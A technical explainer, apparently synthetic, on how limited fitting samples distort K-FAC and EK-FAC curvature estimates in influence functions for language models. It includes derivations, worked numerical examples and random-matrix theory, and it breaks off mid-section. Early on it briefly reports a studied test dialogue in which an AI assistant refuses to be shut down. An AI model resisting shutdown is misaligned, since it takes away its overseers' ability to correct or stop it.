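# Sample-size limits on curvature estimates used to explain large models

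## How curvature is used to explain a model's outputs

Training data attribution is the study of which training examples led a machine learning model to behave as it does. When a language model produces a surprising answer, for example, a researcher may want to know which passages in its training text were responsible. The direct test is to remove a passage, retrain the model and compare the results, but this requires a full training run for each passage, which is too expensive for a large model. Influence functions avoid retraining by using measurements of the existing model to estimate the effect of removing a passage.

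Influence functions come from robust statistics in the 1970s. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought them to deep learning, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) scaled them up to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. One test case in the 2023 paper was a dialogue in which an AI assistant refuses to be shut down. For the largest model, the top-scoring training passage was a science fiction scene in which a ship's computer pleads with the crew to stay. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top passages mostly just shared a few words with the dialogue, such as "continue" and "existing".

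Each of these scores depends on a very large matrix that describes the curvature of the training loss. The exact matrix is impractical to compute, so researchers estimate a simplified version from a sample of text. The sample is finite, while the dimension of the matrix grows with the width of the model. Any error in the estimate changes the scores and may change the list of passages that a reader sees.

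### From one reweighted example to an influence score

A model has many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are written together as a vector θ. The loss L(z, θ) measures how badly the model with parameters θ predicts a training example z. The gradient ∇L(z, θ) is the vector of the loss's partial derivatives, one for each parameter. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases while the others stay fixed.

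Suppose that training has found the parameters θ₀ that minimise the average loss over n examples. Now give one example z a little extra weight ε, and let θ(ε) be the parameters that minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ).

Setting ε = 0 gives back θ₀, and setting ε = −1/n deletes z from the training set. The gradient of a smooth function is zero at its minimum, so for every ε

(1/n) Σᵢ ∇L(zᵢ, θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

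Differentiate this equation with respect to ε and then set ε to zero. The first term changes only because θ(ε) moves, and it contributes H · dθ/dε, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The second term contributes ∇L(z, θ₀). Therefore

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀).

This says how the parameters respond. To get the effect on a query z′ (the output that needs explaining), multiply by the query's gradient, as the chain rule requires. With ε = −1/n, the predicted change in the query's loss after deleting z is

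(1/n) ∇L(z′, θ₀)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀).

Without the constant 1/n, this is the influence score, which is the query gradient times the inverse curvature times the training gradient. The sign convention varies between papers. In *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), a positive score means that deleting z would raise the loss on the query, so z supported the model's behaviour on that query. Koh and Liang instead report the effect of adding weight to z, which flips the sign.

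Why does an inverse appear? Take a model with a single parameter, whose average loss is a parabola with curvature h. Extra weight on an example with gradient g moves the minimum by −εg/h. If the parabola is steep, a small move already costs a lot on all the other examples, so the minimum hardly shifts. Koh and Liang describe this as the "resistance" of the other training points. With many parameters the same thing happens separately along each eigenvector of H, that is, along each direction in which H acts as multiplication by a single number, the eigenvalue. The score is a sum over these directions:

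(query component × training component) / eigenvalue.

Directions with small eigenvalues get the most weight. An error in a small eigenvalue also changes the score far more than an equal error in a large one, which is the main reason estimation noise matters here.

The inverse Hessian can change whether a training example scores as helpful or harmful. Koh and Liang trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, then dropped the inverse Hessian from the score. Every training image of the same digit as the test image then scored as helpful, because pixel values are never negative and so any two images have a positive overlap. With the inverse restored, many images of the same digit scored as harmful.

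*Influence Functions & Preconditioners*, a documentation page for the open-source attribution library Bergson, describes influence functions roughly as a "preconditioned gradient similarity search". This means multiplying the query gradient by the inverse curvature matrix once, then taking the dot product of the result with the gradient of each candidate training example.

### Replacing the Hessian

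The derivation assumes that training reached a unique minimum, which is usually false for large neural networks. Many parameter settings fit the data equally well, so the Hessian has eigenvalues of zero and cannot be inverted. Developers also stop training before it converges, and away from a minimum the Hessian can have negative eigenvalues.

The usual remedy is to keep only the well-behaved part of the Hessian. Write u for the network's outputs, which in a language model are the raw scores for each possible next token. As Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, set out, the chain rule splits the Hessian into two pieces, H = G + R. The first is the Gauss–Newton matrix,

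G = average over examples of Jᵀ Hᵤ J,

where J holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters and Hᵤ holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. The remainder R contains the second derivatives of the network itself. Dropping R amounts to treating the network as linear in its parameters near θ₀. For the usual language-model loss, cross-entropy, Hᵤ never has negative eigenvalues, and so neither does G.

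Hong and colleagues list the conditions under which R is negligible, such as near-perfect predictions on every training example, or a network so wide that it behaves almost linearly throughout training. Under other conditions, R can contribute positive or negative curvature, which G leaves out.

The Gauss–Newton matrix has a second form, and this one brings in statistics. The Fisher matrix is

F = average of ∇L ∇Lᵀ,

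where the average runs over real inputs but over labels that one samples from the model's own predictions. Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch*, show why F equals G for cross-entropy: Hᵤ depends on the model's predicted probabilities and not on which label actually occurred. So the curvature matrix is also a covariance matrix of gradients (uncentred, meaning that nobody subtracts the mean). Anyone who estimates it from a sample faces the same difficulties as anyone estimating a large covariance matrix.

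To estimate the Fisher for a language model, researchers feed in real text, draw a next token at each position from the model's predicted distribution, and compute the gradient as though that token were the right answer. Drawing tokens at random adds noise to the estimate. Dangel and colleagues find that the estimate converges to the true Fisher as the number of sampled labels per input grows.

The empirical Fisher uses the labels already in the data instead of sampled ones, which makes it a different matrix. Suppose there are only two possible tokens and the model gives the first a probability of 0.9. The output curvature Hᵤ is then 0.09 times a fixed matrix with 1s on the diagonal and −1s off it. The empirical Fisher replaces the 0.09 with 0.01 if the first token is the one in the data, and with 0.81 if the second is. These values average to 0.09 only if the first token occurs nine times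 in ten when the model gives it a probability of 0.9.

Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, argue that the conditions under which the empirical Fisher matches the true Fisher are unlikely to hold in practice, and that the empirical Fisher does not generally capture second-order information. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that TrackStar, a leading attribution method for language models, still relies on an empirical Fisher of compressed gradients, whereas K-FAC, described next, approximates the true Fisher. Some papers also use "Gauss–Newton" for the empirical Fisher.

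### K-FAC for one linear layer

G is still far too big to use directly, since a model with a billion parameters gives it a billion rows and a billion columns. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) replaces G with a manageable approximation. Martens and Grosse (2015) designed K-FAC to speed up training, in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, and attribution researchers later borrowed it.

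A weight matrix W with d inputs and k outputs receives a vector of activations a from the layer below and computes s = Wa. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, gives δ, the gradient of the loss with respect to s. A small change in the weight Wᵢⱼ changes sᵢ by aⱼ times as much, so the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight is δᵢaⱼ. The gradient with respect to W is therefore the outer product δaᵀ, a k-by-d matrix built from just two vectors.

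The curvature matrix for this layer needs the average product of every pair of gradient entries, E[δᵢ aⱼ δₘ aₗ]. K-FAC makes two approximations. It ignores all curvature between different layers, so that each layer has its own separate block. Within a layer, it treats the activations as statistically independent of the output gradients, so that the average splits in two:

E[δᵢ aⱼ δₘ aₗ] ≈ E[aⱼ aₗ] · E[δᵢ δₘ].

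The first factor is an entry of the activation covariance A = E[aaᵀ], and the second is an entry of the gradient covariance S = E[δδᵀ]. The products of these entries make up the Kronecker product A ⊗ S, which replaces each entry of A with that entry times the matrix S.

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full block has about 281 trillion entries. A and S have about 17 million each. Inversion is cheap as well, because the inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the inverses. For a gradient V in the shape of the weight matrix, multiplying by the inverse curvature reduces to

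S⁻¹ V A⁻¹.

Martens and Grosse list as an advantage that the memory and compute needed to store and invert the matrix do not depend on how much data was used to estimate it. For attribution, this is also a drawback, because A has the same shape whether it was fitted on a thousand tokens or a billion, and readers cannot tell from the memory or compute how much data was used.

The independence assumption introduces no error in linear regression with squared error, where Dangel and colleagues show that the Gauss–Newton matrix is exactly a Kronecker product. In a deep network, activations and gradients generally depend on each other. Hong and colleagues give the example of inputs that produce both large activations and large errors, a dependence that K-FAC cannot represent.

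In a language model, the same weight matrix acts on every token in a sequence, so the gradient for the sequence is a sum of outer products, one per token. Grosse and colleagues note that the curvature would be T times that of a single token if the contributions of T tokens were independent and identically distributed, and T² times if they were identical. Real text falls between these extremes, probably at different points for different directions, since grammatical roles change from word to word while the topic persists. Grosse and colleagues fit A and S as though tokens were independent and rely on the correction described below to account for the dependence.

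### EK-FAC: new eigenvalues for the old eigenvectors

A has d eigenvectors and S has k. Each pair, one from A and one from S, defines a direction in the space of the layer's weights, so there are d × k directions, as many as there are weights. K-FAC sets the curvature along each direction to the product of the pair's eigenvalues. This product is generally wrong if activations and gradients are dependent.

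George, Laurent and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis*, proposed keeping the directions and measuring the curvatures afresh. The resulting method, eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC or EK-FAC, runs as follows:

1. Estimate A and S from a sample, and compute their eigenvectors.
2. Go through the data again, and express each whole gradient (summed over tokens, in a language model) in terms of the paired directions.
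3. For each direction, average the squared component. These averages, Λ, replace K-FAC's products.

Damping adds a positive constant λ to every eigenvalue of the curvature matrix before it is inverted. The columns of P and Q are the eigenvectors of A and S, respectively. Applying the damped inverse to V takes three steps, which *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) summarises as rotating, rescaling and rotating back. The first step is to compute QᵀVP, the second is to divide each entry by the matching entry of Λ plus λ, and the third is to multiply the result by Q on the left and Pᵀ on the right.

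George and colleagues prove that no other choice of eigenvalues for these eigenvectors comes closer to the full matrix, measured by the sum of squared differences between entries. They also warn that this guarantee does not extend to the inverse, which influence scores use. The eigenvectors still come from A and S alone, so if the sample was too small to determine them, re-estimating the eigenvalues in the second pass does not correct them.

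EK-FAC has become a common choice for language models. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) follows Grosse and colleagues in applying it to multilayer perceptron layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) applies it to individual attention heads, which move information between tokens, to trace which training text produced those heads.

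### A two-by-two example

Consider a layer with two inputs and two outputs, and a fitting sample of only two examples. In the first, the activations are (2, 2) and the output gradient is (2, 0). In the second, they are (1, −1) and (0, 1). Averaging the outer products gives

A = [2.5, 1.5; 1.5, 2.5] and S = [2, 0; 0, 0.5],

with semicolons separating the rows. The eigenvectors of A are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 4, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue 1. Those of S are simply the two outputs, with eigenvalues 2 and 0.5.

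A candidate training example from outside the fitting sample has gradient [3, 1; 0, 0], and the query has gradient [2, 0; 0, 0]. Without curvature correction, the example's score is the dot product of the two gradients, 6. The table splits this score across the four directions.

| Input eigenvector | Output | K-FAC eigenvalue | EK-FAC eigenvalue | Query × training component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
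| (1, 1)/√2 | first | 8 | 16 | 4 |
| (1, −1)/√2 | first | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, 1)/√2 | second | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −1)/√2 | second | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Undamped K-FAC gives 4/8 + 2/2 = 1.5. Multiplying out S⁻¹VA⁻¹ and taking the dot product with the query gives the same number. Undamped EK-FAC is undefined here because it requires dividing by zero. With λ = 1, K-FAC gives 4/9 + 2/3, or about 1.1, and EK-FAC gives 4/17 + 2/1, or about 2.2.

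Unlike K-FAC's eigenvalues, EK-FAC's reproduce the curvature of these two examples exactly. But most of the EK-FAC score comes from the second row, where the eigenvalue is zero only because neither example had a gradient in that direction. A third example might well have had one. K-FAC gives that direction an eigenvalue of 2, which comes from the independence assumption rather than from any observed gradient. It isn't obvious from two examples which score is closer to what a large sample would give.

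### What the scores should be compared with

There are two common yardsticks for judging whether a set of influence scores is any good, and they correspond to different questions.

The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, tests how well influence scores predict the outputs of retrained models. The evaluator draws many random subsets of the training data, trains a new model on each and records its output on the query. The predicted output for each subset is usually the sum of the influence scores of its examples. LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs. A value of 1 means the scores put the retrained models in exactly the right order, and 0 means they do no better than chance. Because LDS depends only on the order, multiplying all the scores by the same positive number does not change it.

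The other standard for judging influence scores avoids retraining from scratch. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, asked why influence scores for neural networks often match retraining poorly, and they divided the mismatch into five parts. Three parts arise because influence functions and retraining measure different things. Retraining starts from random parameters, whereas influence functions start from the trained ones. Damping keeps the parameters close to where they were. And if the original training stopped early, retraining for longer changes the model in ways unrelated to the deleted example. The other two parts are true errors, which come from using a linear approximation and from computing the inverse only approximately.

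In their experiments the first three parts dominated. So they defined a target that leaves them out, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It is the result of further training, starting from the current parameters θ₀, on the objective

(1/n) Σᵢ D(f(xᵢ, θ), f(xᵢ, θ₀)) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ₀‖².

Here f(xᵢ, θ) is the network's output on input xᵢ. The first term penalises changes to the model's outputs on the training data. D is a Bregman divergence, the gap between the loss at the new outputs and a straight-line extrapolation from the old ones. It is zero if the outputs stay the same. For cross-entropy, minimising D is equivalent to training the model on its own earlier predictions. The second term changes the weight of example z, and the third penalises changes to the parameters.

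With ε = 0, the current parameters already minimise this objective, whether or not the original training had converged. Repeating the earlier derivation then gives

dθ/dε = −(G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀),

where I is the identity matrix, so the damped Gauss–Newton score is the first-order prediction of the PBRF. On this view λ is part of the question being asked, as well as a numerical safeguard.

The PBRF is useful for studying estimation error because it separates a bad curvature estimate from a mismatch with retraining. In Bae and colleagues' scheme, noise in A, S or Λ would count as error in computing the inverse. Grosse and colleagues checked their scores against the PBRF, but they left open how well the PBRF itself captures the training phenomena they wanted to understand.

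## Model width against the number of fitting samples

The noise in A, S and Λ depends on how much text researchers fit them on, relative to their dimensions. K-FAC and EK-FAC need much less data than a direct estimate of a layer's whole curvature matrix, because they estimate smaller objects. One layer of a large model can have tens of millions of weights, and some researchers fit its curvature on a few thousand sequences. Sample size should be compared with the number of weights only when the whole matrix is estimated directly.

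A feed-forward layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs has 67,108,864 weights. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) traces unwanted behaviour in fine-tuned language models back to the fine-tuning data. Its default fitting sample is 5,000 examples of at most 1,536 tokens each, or at most 7.68 million tokens in total. The paper's main results use attention layers, so the feed-forward layer here is only an illustration.

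### The full gradient covariance

Suppose someone estimated this layer's curvature matrix without K-FAC, by averaging the outer products ggᵀ of N whole-sequence gradients. Each outer product has rank one, meaning that it has a single nonzero eigenvalue, so the average has rank at most N. With 5,000 gradients, at most 5,000 of the 67,108,864 eigenvalues can be above zero, or about one in 13,400. Treating every token as a separate gradient would raise the limit to 7.68 million, which is still only 11% of the number of weights. (Even the full training set may contain fewer examples than the model has parameters, which is a separate limit.)

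Damping makes a singular curvature estimate invertible, but it can't supply the missing curvature. The query gradient has a part that lies in the span of the N sample gradients and a part that is perpendicular to all of them. The damped inverse divides the perpendicular part by λ, so for that part the influence score is an ordinary dot product of gradients, multiplied by a constant.

In an extreme case, *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* estimated an empirical Fisher from 32 examples for about 600 million parameters of a model that takes both images and text. The 32 gradients were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of −0.002, so each one added a new direction instead of helping to estimate a small shared set. Doubling the number of examples increased the share of the gradient that the sample captured by a factor of only about 1.3. Multiplying the query gradient by the damped inverse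 barely changed its direction (cosine 0.987), so the scores were close to those from a method with no curvature correction.

The usual numerical checks did not reveal the problem. The team solved the linear system to a relative error of about one in a million, and separate sets of 32 examples gave nearly identical rankings of the training data, with a rank correlation of 0.993. The rankings agreed largely because damping dominated both estimates. In general, stable rankings alone do not show that a curvature estimate is good, since replacing the curvature matrix with the identity would give perfectly stable rankings. The team switched to EK-FAC.

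### The activation and gradient covariances

K-FAC avoids the rank limit because it never estimates the large matrix directly. For the example layer, A is 4,096 by 4,096 and S is 16,384 by 16,384. Every token supplies one activation vector for A and one output gradient for S, so the relevant sample size is the number of tokens, not sequences.

The rank of a Kronecker product is the product of the two ranks. A ⊗ S can therefore reach its full rank of 67 million once A and S each have full rank, which takes at least 16,384 tokens. Eleven maximum-length sequences contain that many. As in the two-by-two example, much of this rank comes from the independence assumption, so full rank is not evidence that the curvature estimate is accurate.

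By a count of 7.68 million tokens, the fitting sample is about 1,900 times the width of A (d/N ≈ 0.0005) and 470 times the width of S (d/N ≈ 0.002). Shorter examples would reduce this margin. If they averaged 200 tokens, there would be a million tokens, or about 61 for each dimension of S.

The relative error of a sample covariance depends mainly on d/N, the ratio of the vectors' dimension to the number of samples, so dividing the number of matrix entries by N overstates the problem. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimated about 70 billion EK-FAC numbers for a model with 7 billion parameters, using 51.2 million tokens, or nearly 1,400 numbers per token. But each token supplies a whole vector of activations and a whole vector of gradients at every layer.

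### How many independent samples a document provides

These ratios treat tokens as independent, but tokens from the same document usually aren't. In a passage about chess, directions that respond to chess will be active throughout. After nine paragraphs about chess, a tenth adds little information about how strongly those directions vary across the corpus, and much less than a different document would.

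A standard formula from survey sampling puts a number on this. Choose a direction v and let x = (v·a)² for each token, so that the average of x is the entry of A along v. Suppose there are n sequences of T tokens each, and let ρ be the average correlation between the values of x at two different tokens in the same sequence. The variance of the overall average is then 1 + (T − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent tokens. The sample is therefore worth

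N_eff = nT / (1 + (T − 1)ρ)

independent tokens. If ρ is 0, every token counts in full, and if ρ is 1, each sequence counts only once. For long sequences the formula is close to n/ρ, which no longer depends on T, so making the sequences longer hardly helps.

For 5,000 sequences of 1,536 tokens, the formula gives the following.

| ρ | Effective tokens | d/N_eff for A | d/N_eff for S |
|---|---|---|---|
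| 0 | 7,680,000 | 0.0005 | 0.002 |
| 0.01 | 470,000 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| 0.1 | 50,000 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 0.82 | 3.3 |

So S could be short of data even though the raw number of tokens looks ample. At ρ = 0.1 there are only about three effective tokens per dimension, which is enough for full rank but still distorts the eigenvalues noticeably. The worst case in the table is still far better than the ratio of 13,400 for the full gradient covariance.

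ρ is the correlation between squared components, which tends to be smaller than the correlation between the components themselves. If v·a has a mean of zero and is jointly normal across tokens, a correlation of 0.3 between components becomes 0.09 between their squares.

Researchers can also estimate the effective number directly. Average x over the tokens of each sequence, and compute the variance of these averages across sequences. Then

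N_eff = n × (variance of x across tokens) / (variance of the sequence averages).

For example, if the token values have a variance of 1 and the sequence averages have a variance of 0.1, each sequence counts as ten independent tokens, and 5,000 sequences count as 50,000. The same calculation works for S, with output gradients in place of activations. Sequences from the same document, or from near-copies of it, should form one group. Choosing the directions from different text is also better, because eigenvectors of the fitting sample reflect its random variation.

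The same amount of text can be enough for some directions in a layer and too little for others. If dependence between tokens is weak for grammar and strong for topic, as Grosse and colleagues expect, a text sample could determine the grammatical directions well but the topical ones poorly. This would matter for attribution because people who ask where a model's behaviour came from are often interested in topics.

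The number of documents is therefore a better guide than the number of tokens. Suppose that ρ is 0.1 and someone keeps 128 randomly chosen tokens from each of 60,000 sequences. The total is again 7.68 million tokens, but they are equivalent to about 560,000 independent ones instead of 50,000. The drawback is having to run the model on twelve times as many sequences.

### One variance per weight

EK-FAC's second pass deals with dependence between tokens in a different way, and it has a different sample size. Let p be an eigenvector of A and q an eigenvector of S. The component of a sequence's gradient along this pair is

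c = Σₜ (q·δₜ)(p·aₜ),

where the sum runs over the T tokens. Squaring c produces T squared terms, one for each token, and T(T − 1) cross terms between different tokens. The cross terms determine where the curvature falls between T and T² times that of a single token. EK-FAC includes whatever they actually are, separately for each direction, whereas K-FAC leaves them out.

Researchers had extended K-FAC to image models and recurrent networks by making extra assumptions about how the terms in the sum depend on each other. Grosse and colleagues were not convinced that these assumptions suit transformers, so they summed the exact gradients. They note that this is only a partial solution, because dependence between tokens can also create curvature that links one pair of eigenvectors to another, which EK-FAC discards.

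Summing over tokens before squaring leaves one number per sequence for each direction. The example layer therefore has 67,108,864 variances to estimate, and N is 5,000. The small N is less of a problem here than for the full gradient covariance, because each variance is a separate average of 5,000 numbers and the same sequences can be used to estimate all of them. If c follows a normal distribution, the standard error of each estimate is √(2/5,000), or 2%, of the variance. Most of the variances are also nonzero, because a typical gradient has at least a small component along nearly every direction. The two-by-two example had zeros because each of its two gradients lay exactly along one pair of eigenvectors.

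The figure of 2% is too optimistic for directions that matter only occasionally. Suppose c is nonzero in only one sequence out of 1,000, and has the same size each time. A sample of 5,000 then contains about five such sequences, and the standard error is about 45%. If c is nonzero in only one sequence out of 10,000, there is a 61% chance that the sample contains none, which makes the estimated variance zero.

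Some evidence suggests that real gradients are uneven in this way. For a fixed query, an influence score is the dot product of a training gradient with a fixed vector, so the spread of the scores shows how gradients vary along one direction. When Grosse and colleagues scored over 5 million sequences with their 52-billion-parameter model, the highest scores followed a power law for most queries. For three of the queries, including the one about shutdown, the fitted power law has an infinite standard deviation. Averages of squares from such a distribution stabilize very slowly. The Fisher matrix uses sampled labels instead of real ones, so its gradients may be better behaved, but assuming an error of 2% would be unwise.

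### Splitting large factors into blocks

EK-FAC also takes a lot of memory. For the example layer, the eigenvectors of A and S and the variances in Λ together contain 5.25 times as many numbers as the layer has weights. Most of these numbers are in the eigenvectors of S. To save memory on their largest model, Grosse and colleagues split A and S into two diagonal blocks each and set everything outside the blocks to zero. In the example layer, this would replace A with two matrices of width 2,048 and S with two of width 8,192, halving the memory for the covariances.

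Splitting also eases the sample-size problem, although that was not its purpose. With two blocks, each block still uses all the tokens but has half the dimension, which halves its aspect ratio. When ρ is 0.1, the ratio for S would fall from 0.33 to about 0.16 with two blocks and 0.08 with four. But splitting ignores any covariance between coordinates in different blocks, and a larger sample would not recover it. Splitting therefore makes most sense when the sample is too small to measure those covariances well.

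Ruis and colleagues used two blocks for their 7-billion-parameter model and four for their 35-billion-parameter model. They tested the approximation on a much smaller model and found that it changed the scores only slightly.

### Fitting samples in published work

Published fitting samples range from thousands to millions of sequences. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses one of the largest. The paper applies influence functions to find the training sentences that help small language models learn grammar.

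| Source | Model | Fitting sample | Curvature estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | 810 million to 52 billion parameters | Size not given in the methods or setup; sequences of 512 tokens | EK-FAC, two blocks for the largest model |
| Ruis and colleagues | 7 and 35 billion parameters | 100,000 documents of 512 tokens, the same for both models | EK-FAC, two and four blocks |
| Kowal and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B | 5,000 examples by default, up to 1,536 tokens each | EK-FAC |
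| Dai and colleagues, main study | About 67 million parameters, width 768 | All 2,442,181 training sentences | EK-FAC, empirical Fisher |
| Dai and colleagues, preliminary check | A published model from earlier work | 8,192 sentences | EK-FAC, empirical and true Fisher |
| Sindlinger and colleagues | GPT-2 small and medium | 5,000,000 sentences in the grammar experiments | K-FAC on compressed gradients |

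In the main grammar study, the sample is large enough for every single-layer estimate. The hidden and feed-forward layers both have width 768, so each weight matrix has 589,824 weights, and there are about four sentences per weight. Even a layer's full gradient covariance could have full rank. A and S have more than 3,000 sentences per dimension, before counting the separate tokens in each sentence. The sample size would still limit the rank only of a matrix covering all the layers together, since the study's 48 weight matrices contain about 28 million weights.

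Dai and colleagues tested whether the empirical Fisher would give different results from the true Fisher. They fitted both versions on 8,192 sentences and scored 500,000 sentences with each. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.998, and the top 60,000 sentences overlapped by 97%. Because both versions were fitted on the same number of sentences, the comparison can't show what would happen with a larger sample. Some of the agreement was probably automatic, because activations don't depend on the labels. If both versions used the same 8,192 sentences, they had exactly the same A.

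Ruis and colleagues used the same documents to fit both models so that they could compare them. The number of EK-FAC values to estimate rose from about 70 billion for the smaller model to about 320 billion for the larger. If the larger model's layers are wider, its factors had less text per dimension, although the change from two blocks to four has the opposite effect. A larger fitting sample would probably have been feasible, since they scored 5 million documents, fifty times as many as they used for fitting, and describe computing the gradients of those documents as the bottleneck.

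Readers can't do this calculation for the paper by Grosse and colleagues, because neither the description of the method nor the experimental setup gives the size of the fitting sample. This omission matters because one of the paper's main findings is a comparison between models of different sizes. If they used the same amount of text for the 810-million-parameter and 52-billion-parameter models, the curvature estimates behind the two lists of passages could have quite different amounts of noise.

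## How a sample covariance errs in high dimension

Statisticians can predict much of the error in an estimated covariance matrix from the aspect ratio d/N, where d is the dimension and N is the sample size. Chalvidal, Coeurdoux and Vanden-Eijnden (2026) explain in *Covariance Shrinkage via Stochastic Interpolation* that when d is not small compared with N, large eigenvalues are overestimated, small ones are underestimated, and noise also perturbs the eigenvectors. A and S both have these errors, and inverting them amplifies the errors in the small eigenvalues.

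### The Marchenko–Pastur law

In the simplest case, the true covariance is the identity matrix, so the data vary equally in every direction and every true eigenvalue is 1. Suppose the sample covariance is the average of the outer products of 10,000 independent vectors, each with 1,000 normally distributed entries. Its individual entries are accurate. The off-diagonal entries, which should be 0, are typically off by 0.01. The estimated variance along any direction chosen in advance has a standard error of √(2/10,000), or 1.4%.

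The eigenvalues are much less accurate, running from about 0.47 to about 1.73, because the small errors in the matrix's million entries add up. The average squared distance between the sample eigenvalues and 1, their true value, equals the sum of the squared errors of all the entries, divided by d. There are d² entries with a typical squared error of 1/N, so this average is d/N, which is 0.1 here. A typical eigenvalue is therefore off by √0.1, or about 0.32. The estimate is inaccurate along its own eigenvectors because the entries' errors reinforce one another in those directions.

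The Marchenko–Pastur law gives the whole distribution. Write γ for d/N. Suppose that the vectors are independent, that the entries within each vector are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and that d and N both grow while γ stays fixed. Then the sample eigenvalues settle into the density

√((b − x)(x − a)) / (2πγx), for x between a = (1 − √γ)² and b = (1 + √γ)².

If γ is above 1, a fraction 1 − 1/γ of the eigenvalues are exactly zero, because N vectors cannot span d dimensions. The entries don't have to be normally distributed, but the largest and smallest eigenvalues converge to the edges a and b only if the entries also have a finite fourth moment, which rules out very heavy tails.

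When d/N is 0.1, the formula gives the range above. When d/N is 0.5, the eigenvalues spread from 0.09 to 2.91, so the largest is about 34 times the smallest even though the true values are all equal. When d/N is 4, three quarters of the eigenvalues are zero and the rest lie between 1 and 9. The average eigenvalue is 1 in all three cases, so checking the total variance would not reveal the problem.

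A more general version of the law covers any true spectrum. *Spurious Information in Large Markets* (Rice, 2026) derives both versions for Gaussian data. The general version is an equation that usually must be solved numerically, and it also gives the effective damping used in a later section.

### What inversion does to the error

Inversion turns the smallest eigenvalues into the largest. It also makes the matrix too large on average. Eigenvalues of 0.5 and 1.5, for example, average to 1, but their reciprocals average to 1.33. For Gaussian data there is an exact formula. If Σ is the true covariance and Σ̂ is the sample covariance, then for N above d + 1

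average of Σ̂⁻¹ = N/(N − d − 1) × Σ⁻¹.

When d is large and N is well above d, the factor is close to 1/(1 − d/N). The next table gives this average and the range of the individual inverse eigenvalues for an identity covariance, where all of them should be 1.

| d/N | Smallest | Average | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.58 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 0.26 | 10 | 380 |

A constant factor would scale every influence score equally, without changing their order. The spread of the inverse eigenvalues is a bigger problem, because it gives some directions far more weight than others purely by chance. Their standard deviation relative to their mean is √(γ/(1 − γ)), where γ = d/N. This is 0.33 at γ = 0.1 and 1 at γ = 0.5.

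The extra log loss from predicting new data with an estimated covariance instead of the true one rises steeply as N approaches d. Rice calculates this loss for the daily returns of 49 industry portfolios. With 249 days of data, the expected extra loss is about 3.5 nats (the natural-log unit of information) per future day. With 59 days, about a quarter as many, it is about 120 nats, or roughly 34 times as large.

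Once d exceeds N, the sample covariance has no inverse. Some statisticians then use a pseudo-inverse, which inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and leaves the zeros alone. When the true covariance is the identity, the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the sample covariance is near zero at d = N and moves away from zero as d grows. The pseudo-inverse is therefore least stable when the sample size and the dimension are about equal. Caner, Capponi and colleagues (2026), in *A Non-Asymptotic Class of Dense Precision Matrix Estimators*, find signs of a similar pattern, known as double descent, for one estimator of an inverse covariance, but they do not prove that the error must rise and then fall.

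### Two inverses multiplied together

K-FAC inverts A and S separately and combines the results. If the two estimates are statistically independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages, so the inverse of A ⊗ S is too large by about

1/(1 − d_A/N) × 1/(1 − d_S/N),

where d_A and d_S are the dimensions of the two matrices.

Suppose d/N is 0.1 for A and 0.5 for S. The average inflation is then 1.1 × 2, or about 2.2. The errors in individual directions also multiply. If both true covariances are the identity, the inverse curvature should be 1 in every direction, but the estimates range from about 0.2 to 25. For the feed-forward layer in the previous section, with 5,000 sequences and a token correlation of 0.1, the ratios were 0.08 and 0.33. If the effective number of tokens can stand in for N, the average inflation for that layer is about 1.6.

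In practice, researchers estimate A and S from the same tokens. The two estimates would still be independent if activations and output gradients were independent, as K-FAC assumes. Where that assumption fails, the product formula is only approximate. Fitting A on one half of the documents and S on the other would restore independence but double both aspect ratios.

EK-FAC replaces the products of eigenvalues with new measurements from a second pass over text. This removes the spread caused by sampling error only if the second pass uses new text. The eigenvectors then count as directions picked in advance, and the variance along such directions is easy to measure. In the identity example, the new eigenvalues would all be close to 1. If the second pass reuses the original text, the eigenvectors still line up with that sample's errors. When activations and gradients are independent and each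 token counts as its own example, the result is nearly the same products as K-FAC. EK-FAC's correction for dependence between activations and gradients works with either text.

### Which directions a sample can recover

When the true covariance is the identity, no direction is special, so it doesn't matter which eigenvectors the estimate has. To study eigenvector error, statisticians use the spiked covariance model, in which the true covariance has an eigenvalue ℓ above 1 along a unit vector v and eigenvalues of 1 in all directions orthogonal to v. The natural estimate of v is v̂, the eigenvector of the sample covariance with the largest eigenvalue.

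This estimate works only if ℓ is above a threshold,

ℓ > 1 + √(d/N).

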